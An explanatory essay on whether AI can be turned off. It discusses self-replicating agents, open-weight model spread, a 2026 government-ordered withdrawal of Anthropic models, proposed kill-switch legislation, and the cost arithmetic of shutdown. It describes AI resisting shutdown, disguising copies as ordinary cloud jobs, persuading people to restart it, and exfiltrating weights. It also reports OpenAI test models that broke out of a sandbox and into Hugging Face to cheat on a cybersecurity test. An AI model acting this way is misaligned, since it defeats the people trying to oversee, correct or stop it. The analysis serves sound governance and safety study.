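*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, gives four reasons to doubt that AI can simply be turned off. People may realise their mistake too late. A decentralised system may have no central switch. If AI helps run power grids, communications and the financial system, shutting it down may do enormous damage. And a system may resist being shut down because that would prevent it from achieving its goal.

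Theorists have given resistance the most attention. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted Turing's remark and asked how hard it would be to carry out his idea if a robot could disable its own switch. In practice, whoever controls the machine can usually end the program whatever the model does, and in recent tests most models stopped when told to. A system that resisted successfully would probably do so by undermining one of the other assumptions. It might avoid notice, copy itself to other machines, or persuade people that they couldn't manage without it.

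Stopping a few important copies of a self-replicating AI may be enough to end a harmful task, but making sure the system never comes back requires finding every copy.

### The claim that AI could no more be unplugged than a virus

The Effective Altruism Forum post that lists five famous outbreaks reaches the opposite conclusion, that nobody could unplug a superintelligence. Besides the point that models are just files, it gives two other reasons. A copy could look like an ordinary data-analysis job on a cloud service, so people might believe they had shut the system down while it was still running. A capable AI could also persuade somebody to restart it.

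One reader doubted that future AI systems could hide as viruses do. The reader pointed out that the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, takes up 400 gigabytes, so it would take hours to download at home and wouldn't fit on a typical laptop, and future systems might be even larger. This is a good objection for large models and household computers, but it is weaker for company servers, and for small models if they keep improving.

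A bigger problem is that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the AI has already spread. Each outbreak on the list involved a program that had reached machines its author didn't control. The list leaves out programs that their authors deleted before they spread, because nobody has heard of those. It therefore shows that some worms are hard to stop once they are loose, but not that a dangerous program will get loose. A hosted model starts on machines whose owner can stop it at any time. The comparison with a worm applies only after somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, or the model itself copies them to outside machines.

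Even then, the copies need machines that can run them, they must spread faster than people remove them, and those that survive must still be able to do harm. The surviving copies of the Conficker worm, for example, did very little.

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warns that people may soon be unable to stop a rogue AI because it could copy its weights out and spread to thousands of computers around the world. Landymore reports this warning in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Ladish's prediction is about systems that can escape, and Palisade's experiment tested only part of that ability.

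Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly thought the study was probably the first to show an AI model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server. But O'Reilly pointed out that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, and knew of nobody who had done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory. O'Reilly also thought a company would easily notice a model's files crossing its network because they are so large.

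Ladish and O'Reilly could both be right, since Ladish describes where the technology is heading and O'Reilly describes how today's models would fare on a monitored network.

### Three cases

The table applies the four assumptions to a hosted model, an open-weight model that many companies use, and copies on machines whose owners don't know about them.

| Assumption | Hosted model | Open-weight model in wide use | Unauthorised copies |
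|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | Not always | Often hard to tell which products contain the model | Doubtful, especially on household devices |
| Someone can reach every copy | Yes, unless the weights have leaked | No | Probably not |
| Someone with authority will bear the cost | Yes in June 2026, after a government order | Often not | Usually, for a single machine |
| The system doesn't prevent it | True so far | True so far | Untested against defenders |

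#### A hosted model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter with an order that covered all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. The weights had never left the servers Anthropic used, so the company only had to stop answering requests.

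The models were unavailable for less than three weeks. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change.

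Nobody had trouble reaching the copies, and there is no sign that either model tried to prevent its withdrawal. The dispute was about whether the danger justified the withdrawal. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could allow the model to be used as a cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

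So Anthropic could stop the models but, if Sacks is right, was unwilling to until the government forced it. The government's authority was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules generally cover handing over a technology, whereas a user of a hosted model sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. If Anthropic had refused to comply and waited for a ruling, the models might have stayed available much longer.

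*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's new arrangements as a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

The withdrawal is good evidence that a provider can turn off a hosted model quickly, but it didn't test whether anyone would notice a system misbehaving on its own initiative. The worry was that people would misuse Fable, and someone had reported the problem to the government.

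The OpenAI incident the following month was a harder test of that. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox by attacking the company's own systems, then broke into Hugging Face, all to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they spent four days on the internet unchecked. Nobody has reported that the models copied themselves, so OpenAI could presumably have ended the attack at any point by stopping its own programs, but it didn't notice in time. Stopping the models also couldn't undo the break-in, and Hugging Face still had to work out what they had done.

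#### Open-weight models: the House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

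Smalley summarises the report as warning that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the two committee chairmen say this about a pattern they see in earlier Chinese technology. A House committee warned about network equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen believe that AI is following the same pattern, though they say that replacing the models "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right, since a single company might need months, while a whole country would first have to find out where the models are.

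Any of the companies could still turn off its own copy of the model in seconds. Replacing it would take months, because the company would need to choose another model, adapt it to its data, test it and change the software built around the old one. A company willing to do without the service could turn the model off without replacing it.

Switching AI off across the whole country also faces a technical obstacle, because nobody can reach every copy of a model. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, whose buyers may never learn where it came from. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that measuring the use of open models is inherently hard, so even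 that count is little help in estimating how many are running.

The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures would help to find and replace the models where American rules apply, but they wouldn't affect copies in other countries or copies held by people who ignore the rules. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

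*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a national or international "Off Switch" for AI as something governments would still have to design and build. It leaves open how far AI could spread before such a switch became infeasible. A switch that stops every copy is already infeasible for models that are public, but governments could still build one for hosted and unreleased models.

The virus argument is stronger for open-weight models than for Anthropic's, because open-weight models have spread. But people spread them on purpose and mostly use them for ordinary work. A model can't be recalled once thousands of companies have copies, but those companies may still control the copies they have.

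#### Copies that nobody authorised

The only evidence about unauthorised copies of AI agents comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers told the agents to spread and gave them vulnerable machines, and nobody tried to stop them. Any claim that such copies would be easy or hard to switch off is therefore partly a guess.

The weakest part of the claim that someone could simply turn the system off seems to be the assumption that people could notice and reach the copies. Few people monitor their household devices, and no one has authority over all the machines.

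People should be more willing to shut down a self-replicating AI than open-weight models in everyday use. The owner of an infected machine gains nothing from the copy and would usually be glad to remove it, even if that meant unplugging the machine for an afternoon. Shutting it down becomes seriously disruptive when defenders can't tell which machines are infected and have to disconnect whole networks, or when an infected machine does something important, such as running a hospital's records.

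No experiment has tested a self-copying agent against a competent security team, so it is also unclear whether an agent could prevent its removal. A capable agent might do much better than an ordinary worm, or it might make so many mistakes that defenders would catch it early.

The virus argument's unstated premise is true here by definition, because the copies are already on other people's machines. Countermeasures might still work, since defenders have ended many ordinary outbreaks without finding every copy. The experiments can't show whether defenders could do the same to agents that run their own models.

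### Unable or unwilling

When people say that they can't turn off a system, they may mean that nobody is able to stop it or that nobody is willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. If the people who control the machines are able but unwilling to stop the system, an order, compensation or a good replacement might change their minds, but none of those would help a developer stop a model running on a stranger's computer.

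Dependence on a system makes people less willing to stop it. Suppose that an operator suspects that an AI system is dangerous. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, H the harm that the system would then do if it kept running, and C the cost of stopping it. The operator pays C even if the alarm turns out to be false. Ignoring everything else, stopping the system is worthwhile if

C < p × H

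or, in other words, if p is greater than C ÷ H.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to check payments for fraud, and a dangerous fault in the agent would cost the bank $20 million. When the agent is new, the staff who used to do the checks still work there, and stopping it costs only $100,000. The bank should stop the agent if there is more than a 0.5% chance that something is seriously wrong. Two years later the staff have left, and stopping the agent would hold up payments and cost $5 million. Now the bank should stop it only if the chance is above 25%. The bank can turn the agent off as easily as before, but the probability of a serious fault must be fifty times as high to justify it.

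Gathering that evidence takes time, so dependence also makes people more likely to act too late. If the agent can copy itself, it could spread during the delay to machines the bank doesn't control. The bank then couldn't stop every copy, even if it wanted to.

*Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), a paper on evolution, makes the most extreme form of the dependence argument. It calls turning off the computers "wishful thinking" because most people would probably be dead within a month if all the world's computers stopped. That may be true, but stopping one AI system doesn't normally require stopping every computer. The argument matters for drastic measures, such as shutting down the internet, and for a future in which one AI system runs a large part of the economy.

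#### The AI Kill Switch Act

After the OpenAI incident, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that the company had lost control of. The government would still depend on the company to carry out the order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about disruption to businesses that use the models.

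Those concerns are the main theme of the CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The article argues that a required kill switch would likewise give attackers a weakness to exploit, as banks, power grids and water systems are starting to use AI agents. It also predicts that foreign governments would avoid American agents if they knew someone in the United States could turn the agents off.

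Attackers who took over such a switch could do a lot of damage. But providers of hosted models can already cut off all their users, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill would mainly change who can order them to do so. A water company that can't cope when its AI agent stops is at risk even without a kill switch, because a software fault or a power cut could also stop the agent.

The article's criticism of the bill's scope is stronger. The draft exempts incidents that happen during structured testing, so it would not cover the OpenAI incident that led to the proposal.

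Organisations can make shutdown cheaper by keeping a second model ready, or enough trained staff to do the most important work by hand, and by practising the switch. If such a fallback cut the bank's cost of stopping its agent from $5 million to $1 million, the bank should stop the agent when the chance of serious trouble reaches 5%, rather than 25%. Fallbacks cost money every year and may never be needed, so companies under pressure to save money are likely to drop them as they come to trust the system.
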